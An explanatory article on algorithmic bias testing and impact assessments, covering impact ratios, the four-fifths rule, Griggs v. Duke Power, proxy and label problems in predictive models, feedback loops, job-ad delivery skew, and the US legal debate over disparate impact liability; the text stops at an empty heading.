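# Algorithmic bias testing and impact assessments: what they measure, why outcomes can discriminate without intent, and their limits

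## What are bias audits and impact assessments, and where do they come from?

Organisations use algorithms to help decide whom to interview, lend to, treat or investigate for fraud. A bias audit compares how such a system treats different groups of people, such as men and women, and reports the results according to a stated standard. In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation works out and documents whom a system may harm and what to do about it, usually before it starts using the system. The calculations used in bias audits came from American disputes over pencil-and-paper employment tests, and impact assessments began in environmental law.

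Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, explain the basic sum with a small example. One hundred men and one hundred women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome, is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio compares each group with the group that does best:

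impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

The ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. This gap is a disparity, which means a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. The tool may have marked women down for something irrelevant to the job, or the women who applied this time may have had less experience. With a hundred people in each group, chance could also account for a good part of the gap.

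The tool in the example is a predictive system. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* explains that most hiring software of this sort uses data about a candidate to infer how well that person might do in the job. The developer starts with training data, which are records of people whose outcomes the firm already knows, such as several thousand past employees. Each record holds inputs (years of experience, answers to a questionnaire, the words of a résumé) and a label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. The label might be the rating a manager gave after a year, which may be a poor stand-in for good work. A learning program adjusts a formula until it reproduces the labels from the inputs as closely as it can. A new applicant has no label yet, so the formula gives a score, an estimate of what the label would be. Someone then picks a threshold, and the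 applicants who score above it go forward. The employer can change the threshold, which can change the impact ratio without any change to the model.

### Tests, audits and assessments

People in the field use these terms loosely, and Brookings notes that "algorithmic audit" still has no settled definition. A bias test is any measurement of how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups, such as the division above. A developer can run one in an afternoon, before or after release, and doesn't have to share the resulting number outside the company.

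A bias audit is a bias test carried out and reported to a stated standard, usually by someone other than the system's builder. The system is normally finished by then and often in use. An audit can cover more than numbers. *Code & conduct* (2024), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends that auditors also examine the organisation's processes and policies. It also recommends repeating audits throughout the system's life, because a tool that looks harmless in the laboratory may discriminate once people use it in a particular setting.

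The impact assessment comes earliest, ideally while the organisation can still change or drop its plan. The organisation that wants to use the system normally writes the assessment itself, listing the people at risk, the harm they might suffer and the steps it promises to take. The assessment may well include a bias test, but it can also cover issues that no ratio will reveal, such as whether a blind applicant could complete the screening tool's questionnaire.

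### Who does the auditing

A company that audits its own system has full access to it but little reason to publish the results. Amazon found that its résumé-analysis tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, which is roughly what an internal check should lead to, but it didn't disclose the problem. According to Brookings, the story came out only a few years later, through a Reuters reporter.

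In a commissioned (second-party) audit, the company pays a separate organisation to do the work, and the auditor sees only what the contract allows, which can be very little. HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which read the company's documentation for a single assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders. ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or evaluate its models directly. It concluded from the documents that the assessment met a legal bar for non-discrimination. Brookings reports that HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the audit itself behind a nondisclosure agreement.

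Pymetrics, another vendor, gave researchers at Northeastern University its documentation, data and source code. The researchers examined seven models, some drawn at random from recent clients, without telling the company beforehand what they would do. They received payment as a grant before the results were in and kept the right to publish. Even so, they did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models.

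Brookings considers it relevant that the thorough audit came from academics with other sources of income and the thin one from a firm that depends on its clients for revenue. That is plausible, but two audits cannot settle it, since the terms of access also differed. The general point about incentives still seems right. A financial auditor who keeps approving the books of companies that then collapse will lose investors' trust. A discriminatory hiring model does not make a company collapse, and the people it harms are scattered and have trouble detecting the harm, so a lenient auditor of algorithms has much less to fear.

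Independent auditors, mostly academics, journalists and campaign groups, do not work for a client. They usually lack internal access to a system, so they have to test it from the outside. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022) describes how Joy Buolamwini did this at MIT with commercial facial-analysis software, finding error rates of up to 34% for women of colour, compared with 0.8% for white men. The Ada Lovelace Institute judges that independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than internal teams, but acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of an independent auditor.

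### Griggs and the three-step test

An employer can break American discrimination law without meaning any harm, because the law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, as when an employer sets a higher threshold for women than for men. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group (people who share such a characteristic) without sufficient justification, whatever the intent.

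Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, did not originally provide for disparate impact claims, as Spiropoulos points out in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the law to allow these claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971).

Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the Black employees could work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four operating departments. Since 1955 the company had required new employees to have a high school diploma to start in any department except Labor. When it stopped restricting Black employees to Labor in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to anyone transferring out of that department. On 2 July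 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A little later it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have kept out about half of them.

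None of these rules mentioned race, and the court of appeals found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not dispute that finding, and even noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for undereducated employees who wanted high school training. It still ruled for the workers, without dissent.

The evidence that the requirements had unequal effects came from outside the plant. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives impact ratios of about 0.35 for the diploma and 0.10 for the tests. The company had never studied whether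 the requirements had any bearing on the jobs, so it could offer only its own judgment that they would improve the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotions.

The Court held that good intentions do not excuse a procedure that works as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and is unrelated to job capability. It did not forbid tests, but it required them to measure "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". It also said that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified people.

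Congress later wrote disparate impact into the statute, in 1991. The official summary of the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the order of argument:

1. The person complaining shows that a practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer may answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer proves that, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative which serves its legitimate needs with less disparate impact. This is the less discriminatory alternative.

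If the women in the opening example brought such a claim, they would start from the two selection rates, 0.5 and 0.4. The employer might reply with evidence that people with higher scores do better in the job. The women might then show that the tool predicts just as well without one of its questions, and that dropping the question would raise their selection rate to 0.47. An audit that reports only an impact ratio provides evidence for the first of these steps but not for the other two.

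European Union and British law similarly distinguish direct discrimination, which is close to disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if the organisation can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, so the search for a less harmful alternative is part of that justification rather than a separate step.

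### Where the four-fifths rule came from

After *Griggs*, officials had to decide how big a gap should worry them. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the usual threshold of 80% to regulatory guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for the figure, only an anecdotal account of the drafting. By that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the staff who would enforce the guidance could not run one. Some wanted a cut-off of 70% and others wanted 90%, so they compromised on 80%. A federal memo of 1974 used that figure as a trigger for closer scrutiny. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which included it.

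The rule was attractive for administrative reasons, since the EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year to sort through. The agencies explained at the time that they meant the rule to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, not to define discrimination in law.

Under the EEOC's Guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of candidates.

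The screening tool's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it is at the threshold, not below it. If 39 women had advanced instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail. Computer scientists later turned the rule into a formula called "disparate impact", which flags any ratio of 0.8 *or less*, so the tool already fails by their definition. Watkins and Chen raise a strong objection to this translation. A rule for sorting an agency's caseload is now treated as a verdict, although it covers only part of the first legal step, and even there courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

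The less famous parts of the Guidelines probably matter more. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must generally validate it by showing that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance, that the test's content represents the job (a typing test for a typist, say), or that the test measures a characteristic important for doing the job well. During a validity study, the employer should also look for alternatives with less adverse impact. A procedure with no adverse impact generally raises no problem under Title VII, as the agencies explained in the Federal Register (1978), so a test unrelated to the job can still pass.

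The Guidelines also contain a "bottom line" policy, under which the agencies usually do not examine the separate stages of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. Audits of hiring software, by contrast, tend to examine one tool and leave out the recruiters and interviews that come before and after it, and Gerchick and colleagues regard them as incomplete for that reason. The Guidelines may soon lose the support of the EEOC, their main sponsor. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that a proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, and according to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026.

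### Testers and matched résumés

Bias audits also grew out of field experiments. Balakrishnan, summarising a history by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, dates the first such studies to the 1940s and 1950s, before statutes protected civil rights. Activists ran them to make discrimination visible, with the affected communities organising the work and researchers supporting it. The studies took a lot of work and brought participants little reward, so researchers moved towards correspondence studies, in which they contact employers under invented identities. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in whether the name suggested a white or a Black applicant. Résumés with Black-sounding names received fewer callbacks.

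In a paired test, the researcher changes only a sign of group membership and checks whether the decision changes. Such experiments also measure discrimination in the human decisions that software is replacing. Brookings cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years.

Calculating an impact ratio requires the employer's records, which outsiders seldom have. Anyone who can submit an application can run a paired test, but it detects something closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact, so the two methods can easily give different results. For example, software that never reads the name will pass a test that swaps names, but may still select women at four-fifths of the rate for men. Paired tests are also artificial, as Balakrishnan explains, because they change only the name on a résumé, while a person's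 race is connected to much else in their life. Counting callbacks leaves out who saw the advertisement and what happened at the interview.

### The environmental and privacy line

Impact assessments come from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects, and of the alternatives to it, before going ahead. American courts have read this as a duty to consider the effects before acting, so an agency that has properly described the damage a project would do may still carry it out.

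Privacy officials began adopting impact assessments in the 1990s. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new systems that handle personal information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Algorithmic impact assessments keep the same basic design and share its main weakness, since the body writing the assessment is usually the one that wants the project to go ahead.

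## How can an algorithm discriminate when nobody intends it to?

Duke Power's managers wrote the diploma rule themselves, and anyone could read it. With a predictive model, a learning program derives the rule from past records, so ordinary technical choices about what to predict and which records to use can produce a formula that disadvantages a protected group.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) classifies the ways an algorithm can discriminate without intent, and this section largely follows its list, which tracks the steps of building a model. The developer defines the outcome to predict, gathers and labels examples, and chooses the inputs, and a group can be disadvantaged at each step. Even sound inputs can act as proxies, meaning they carry information about a protected characteristic without naming it. Barocas and Selbst call the resulting discrimination "almost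 always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use", which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court. They also describe masking, in which someone uses a model to hide deliberate discrimination. The list has no separate headings for feedback loops or the delivery of online advertising, though both are important in practice.

### The wrong label

Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing and appointments to its sickest patients. It can't directly measure how much care people will need next year, so it uses a model that predicts what their care will cost. Two patients have the same illnesses with the same severity. One patient's care cost $10,000 last year. The other's cost $7,000 because she lives far from the clinic and sees specialists less often. Each patient's costs will be the same next year as last year, and the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost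 above $8,000.

A perfect cost model predicts that one patient will cost $10,000 and another, equally ill, will cost $7,000, so the hospital admits only the first to its programme. The model does not use race as an input. But if Black patients are more often in the second patient's position, the programme will pass over Black patients who are as ill as the white patients it admits. Making the model more accurate would not fix this, because its cost predictions are already correct.

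Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a widely used commercial product. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the hospital's care programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients above the 55th percentile.

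Black and white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score went on to have similar health care costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A score that means the same thing in every group is called calibrated, and an auditor who checked calibration against costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

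The two findings can both be true because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest that transport, job and child care demands, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients may contribute, but their data do not show how much each does.

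To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a list in which they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure doesn't measure the effect of changing the label, because the simulation used hindsight about which illnesses patients turned out to have, and a real model has to predict them. People often misread it this way, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the label separately by training three new models in the same way, again without race, on two-thirds of their data and checking them on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

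| Label the model predicts | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which is presumably the purpose of a care programme. Ragnedda and Ruiu are right on the central point that the original model was "competently predicting the wrong thing".

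The doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result covers only scores in one company's data, and the study provides no evidence on whether more Black patients later received care.

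A recent lawsuit alleges something similar about layoffs. *Meta accusé d'utiliser l'IA pour sélectionner les employés à licencier* (La Télé, 2026) reports that 26 employees accuse Meta of using productivity-ranking software to help choose whom to lay off. They say the ranking fell for people who had taken medical or parental leave or asked for disability adjustments. Meta replies that people, not AI, made the decisions. If the employees are right about the ranking, it treated how much someone produced in a period as a measure of how well they worked while they were there.

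### Labels that record past decisions

Many of the labels that models are trained to predict are people's opinions, such as a manager's rating or an earlier hiring decision. A model that predicts these opinions well will reproduce whatever prejudice went into them. Decades ago, a British medical school used a program designed to imitate its own admissions decisions, which had disfavoured women and applicants with foreign-sounding names. The program disfavoured them too. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the school as its example of biased training data.

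An algorithm can also learn prejudice from its users. A dating app that bases its recommendations on past likes will pick up its users' racial preferences even if its staff have none. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) describes how the dating app Breeze suspected that its own matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the suspicion justified.

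The best-known case is the résumé tool that Amazon abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each recognising about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models were trained on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

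It is plausible that Amazon's tool copied biased hiring decisions, as writers usually say, but Dastin's sources did not specify which outcome the models predicted. The shortage of women in the data may have caused some of the bias by itself. Amazon shut the tool down partly because of this bias and partly because it often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

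### Missing people and weak inputs

A learning program looks for the formula with the fewest errors overall, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose the training data covers 950 people from one group and 50 from another, and an adjustment to the formula would raise accuracy by 2 percentage points for the larger group and lower it by 20 points for the smaller. The program makes the adjustment because it gains 19 correct predictions in the larger group and loses only 10 in the smaller. Joy Buolamwini found that facial-analysis software made errors far more often for women of colour, which is the usual example of what can happen when a group is scarce in the data.

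Barocas and Selbst discuss Boston's Street Bump app, which used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to detect potholes. People in poorer areas had fewer smartphones, so the app would record fewer of the potholes there. If the city chose which roads to repair using only the app's data, it would neglect those areas. City officials recognised the problem and worked to correct it.

Collecting more people does not always help, because the inputs themselves can be less informative about some groups. Imagine a lender that approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. In each of two groups, half the people have a 95% chance and half have a 75% chance. Members of one group have long credit histories, so the lender can tell the safer borrowers from the riskier ones, and it approves half the group. Members of the other have almost no credit history. The best available estimate for every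 one of them is the average, 85%, and the lender approves nobody. The groups are equally creditworthy and the scores are calibrated in both. (With a threshold of 80% the result reverses: everyone with a thin file gets a loan, and the riskier half of the other group does not.)

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found this pattern in American mortgage lending. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), they showed that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because those groups' credit files hold less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates. A developer cannot do this by adjusting the model, because it requires information that the credit files don't contain.

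### Proxies, and why deletion fails

Removing race or sex from the inputs does not always prevent discrimination. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was racially biased even though it left out race. Amazon's engineers edited their programs to make them neutral to the particular words they had noticed, but according to Dastin's sources, the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

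Removing a protected attribute such as sex fails because the rest of a person's record usually contains the same information several times over. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) calls these repetitions "redundant encodings". Each clue may be weak. Suppose a certain degree, a hobby and a turn of phrase are each twice as common on women's résumés as on men's, and are independent of one another within each sex. Among equal numbers of men and women, someone with all three is eight times as likely to be a woman as a man, a probability of 89%. A model with thousands of inputs can distinguish men from women much more accurately, without anyone labeling the clues as related to sex.

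Deleting a protected characteristic, such as sex, from the data can widen the difference in outcomes between groups. The Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) warns employers about software that rejects people with a gap in their CV, because women have such gaps more often. A worked example shows how removing sex from the data could produce such a rule.

One hundred men and one hundred women apply for a job, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have a gap in their work history. The employer's past staff had the same mix. Of the staff without a gap, 80% did well. Of the men with a gap, only 40% did well, because many had lost their previous job for poor work. Of the women with a gap, mostly mothers who had taken time out, 75% did well. The employer advances any applicant whose predicted chance of doing well is at least 70%.

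A model that knows each applicant's sex advances 90 men and all 100 women. If the employer deletes sex from the data, the program can only average over everybody with a gap:

(10 × 40% + 40 × 75%) ÷ 50 = 68%

That is below the threshold, so the employer now advances 90 men and 60 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The women with gaps are rejected because of the records of a few men with gaps. The model cannot separate the two groups because the employer removed sex, the only input that distinguished them.

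Deleting a protected attribute sometimes narrows the gap in outcomes between groups, particularly when the training labels reflect prejudice that the model would otherwise apply directly. Keeping sex as an input can also lead to a claim of disparate treatment. The legal scholar Cofone concludes that blocking protected attributes is ineffective and prefers altering the training data. We can infer almost nothing about a model's outcomes from the fact that it doesn't use race as an input.

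### Feedback loops

In many systems, current decisions determine what data are collected later. Predictive policing software, for example, uses police records to forecast where crime will occur, and police then send patrols there. Police find more offences where they patrol, and they add those offences to the records used for later forecasts.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have patrolled the north more, so their records show 60 offences there and 40 in the south. Predictive policing software sends one extra patrol each month to the district with more recorded crime. Ordinary patrols record 5 offences a month in each district, and the extra patrol records 5 more wherever it goes. After a year, the north has 60 + 12 × 10 = 180 recorded offences and the south has 40 + 12 × 5 = 100. The gap has grown from 20 to 80, although residents of both districts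 behave the same way. Because the extra patrol never goes to the south, the records never show that it would find just as much crime there.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated from survey data that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and was about as common among Black residents as white residents. But the algorithm would have sent police mainly to areas already over-represented in the records, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This was a simulation, so it shows what the method would do with such data, not what any police force did. The feedback loop between patrols and records should also be weaker for crimes like burglary, which victims tend to report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

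A milder version of this problem affects lending and hiring. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it rejected would have. If it wrongly rejects most applicants from some district, its records will contain few cases that could reveal the mistake.

### Advertising jobs to the people likeliest to click

People have to hear about a job before they can apply for it. An employer that advertises on Facebook writes the ad, chooses a target audience and sets a budget. Each time the platform can show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. It picks the winner based on both the bid and its own estimate of how relevant the ad is to the user, so the highest bid does not always win. It bases that estimate largely on how people have responded to past ads.

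In a simplified ad auction, a difference in predicted click rates can keep an ad from reaching any women. Suppose an employer offers $1 per click for an ad recruiting mechanics. The platform estimates a 3% chance that a man will click and a 2% chance that a woman will, so showing the ad is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. A rival ad is worth 2.5 cents for either, so the platform shows the mechanic ad only to men. If the estimates are correct and half the audience is women, then women are 40% of the people who would click if shown the ad, but none of them see it. Real auctions involve many rivals with varying bids, so the audience is usually skewed rather than entirely male.

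Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, measured the skew by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of their own ads. They kept the target audience the same and varied the content or the budget. Their ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, their ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and their ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. These were the most extreme results, and the researchers do not claim that job ads in general have audiences this skewed.

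Two of their other experiments help explain the cause. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men on very low budgets to under 45% men on high ones. Advertisers generally compete harder for women's attention, so an employer with a small budget reaches fewer women without intending to. They also ran ads with stereotypically male or female pictures made over 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, but Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences. Viewers couldn't have reacted to the pictures, so the platform's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

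*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites work by Lambrecht and Tucker in which fewer women than men received an ad for science and technology careers, even though the targeting was gender-neutral. In an earlier experiment with simulated users, Google showed ads for high-salary career coaching more often to the men. The experimenters could not determine whether Google, the advertisers or other users were responsible. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* presents the case as a warning about opaque systems.

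In 2025 two European equality bodies ruled on Facebook's job ads, in cases that began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness. The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, paired them with neutral wording and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), an interview with a lawyer for one of the complainants. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

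The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook advertising in Europe, had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, which acted for the complainants, sets out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules*. The tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to refute but did not. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it finds. Meta acknowledged that a user's gender can be one of the algorithm's data points, as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Meta does not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but this evidently did not prevent the discrimination. The institute found no age discrimination. Its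 decision is not legally binding, although a court that took up the case would have to consider it.

The French equalities regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, also found that Meta's algorithm indirectly discriminated by sex, in a decision dated 10 October (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). In the French tests, women were 93% of the audience for the preschool job and 6% of the audience for the mechanic's job (Napolitano, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, 2026). The regulator gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta said it disagreed and was "assessing our options" (Reuters, via NDTV). By then Meta had already changed its American delivery system under a court-supervised settlement.

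Meta's defence in France was that its system finds the people most interested in an ad, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. Men probably click on mechanic ads more often, and the Global Witness tests did not measure how many women wanted the jobs. But the analogy is weak because readers choose their magazine, while a woman on Facebook has no way of knowing which vacancies she was not shown. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana et al., 2021) also gives evidence against the defence. It tested pairs of ads for jobs that needed the same qualifications at employers with different workforces, such as delivery drivers for Domino's, who are mostly men, and for Instacart, where more drivers are women. Facebook's delivery was skewed in the direction of the existing workforce. The study found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform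 can deliver job ads without it.

### Creating a disparity and passing one on

In some of these cases, the system creates the disparity. The thin-file borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, and the northern district has no more drug dealing than the southern one. In others, the difference exists before anyone builds a model. Obermeyer and colleagues note that credit scores predict outcomes that depend on income, so they incorporate inequalities in employment and pay. A group that earns less because of discrimination elsewhere may actually default more often, and a well-made score will reflect that. Barocas and Selbst similarly distinguish models that inherit the prejudice of earlier decision-makers from models that "reflect the widespread biases that persist in society at large".

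The objection is that a model that reproduces a real difference is making accurate predictions, and that the lender did not cause the inequality. Raising someone's score does not make them more able to repay, and a loan they cannot afford may leave them worse off. On this view, the score only reflects the inequality, and the remedy lies with schools, wages and law enforcement.

This objection is strong, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. The model in the hospital example was accurate only as a prediction of cost. A policing model tested against arrest records will look accurate even if the arrests reflect where police were looking. The advertising auction turned a true difference of 3% against 2% into an audience with no women, so even accurate estimates can lead to a disparity far larger than the difference they measure. Anyone who defends a disparity as accurate should have to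 explain what the label is, who recorded it, and how the system turns scores into decisions.

Some disparities will remain even when the label measures what the organisation really cares about and the records are sound. Barocas accepts that accurate decisions often depend on factors that correlate with protected characteristics. He sees no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation has to be before it is worrying, or how relevant a factor must be to justify using it anyway. More data will not settle this, because the question is who should bear the burden of an inequality that the organisation did not create.

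## Is an unequal outcome without intent against the law?

It can be. In the European Union and Britain, an organisation whose rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage has to justify the rule, whatever it intended. American law on jobs and housing is similar, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing that part of the law and argues that the usual reading of it is unconstitutional. Private plaintiffs can still sue over unequal effects under several of the same laws, and many states have their own laws.

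### The case against liability for effects

The federal government makes its argument most fully in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June addressed to the chair of the EEOC. The Office, part of the Justice Department, advises the rest of the executive branch on the law. The opinion starts from the Constitution, which guarantees equal treatment by the government but not equal results. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate this guarantee merely because it burdens one race more than another. The government also may not avoid the guarantee by pushing private companies to discriminate on its behalf.

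The Office then argues that nearly every job qualification has unequal effects on some group, so an employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to even them out, most directly by taking race into account. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and the white candidates did better. The city risked a disparate impact suit if it kept the results, so it discarded them and denied promotion to people who had earned it. The Office reasons that if Title VII pushes employers into decisions like this, federal law is producing the racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids.

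The Office would keep disparate impact claims but treat unequal effects as evidence for identifying employers who probably intended to discriminate. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Workers would have to prove that the particular practice, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. The employer could then defend the practice by showing that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Workers who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it served the employer equally well, including on cost, and would lose if that was reasonably debatable.

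The weaker standard for business necessity is the biggest change. The Office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job, although Duke Power lost *Griggs* over those same two requirements. The Office attributes that ruling to the company's history of segregation, which it says made intentional discrimination a serious risk. The Court did not base its ruling on that risk, though the risk may well have been real.

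A predictive model would easily meet this standard. The employer that deleted sex from its data began to reject women with gaps in their work history. Among its past staff, 68% of people with a gap did well, compared with 80% of those without one. That difference plausibly connects gaps to the job, so the employer would have its defence, even though the women with gaps did nearly as well as everyone else.

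The Office also objects to the studies that the Uniform Guidelines require of employers whose tests have an adverse impact. Depending on the type of study, an employer must document 19, 25 or 34 items the Guidelines class as essential. The Office considers this far more than Title VII requires, and thinks the burden pushes employers to adjust their selection numbers by race instead of doing the studies.

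### The case for it

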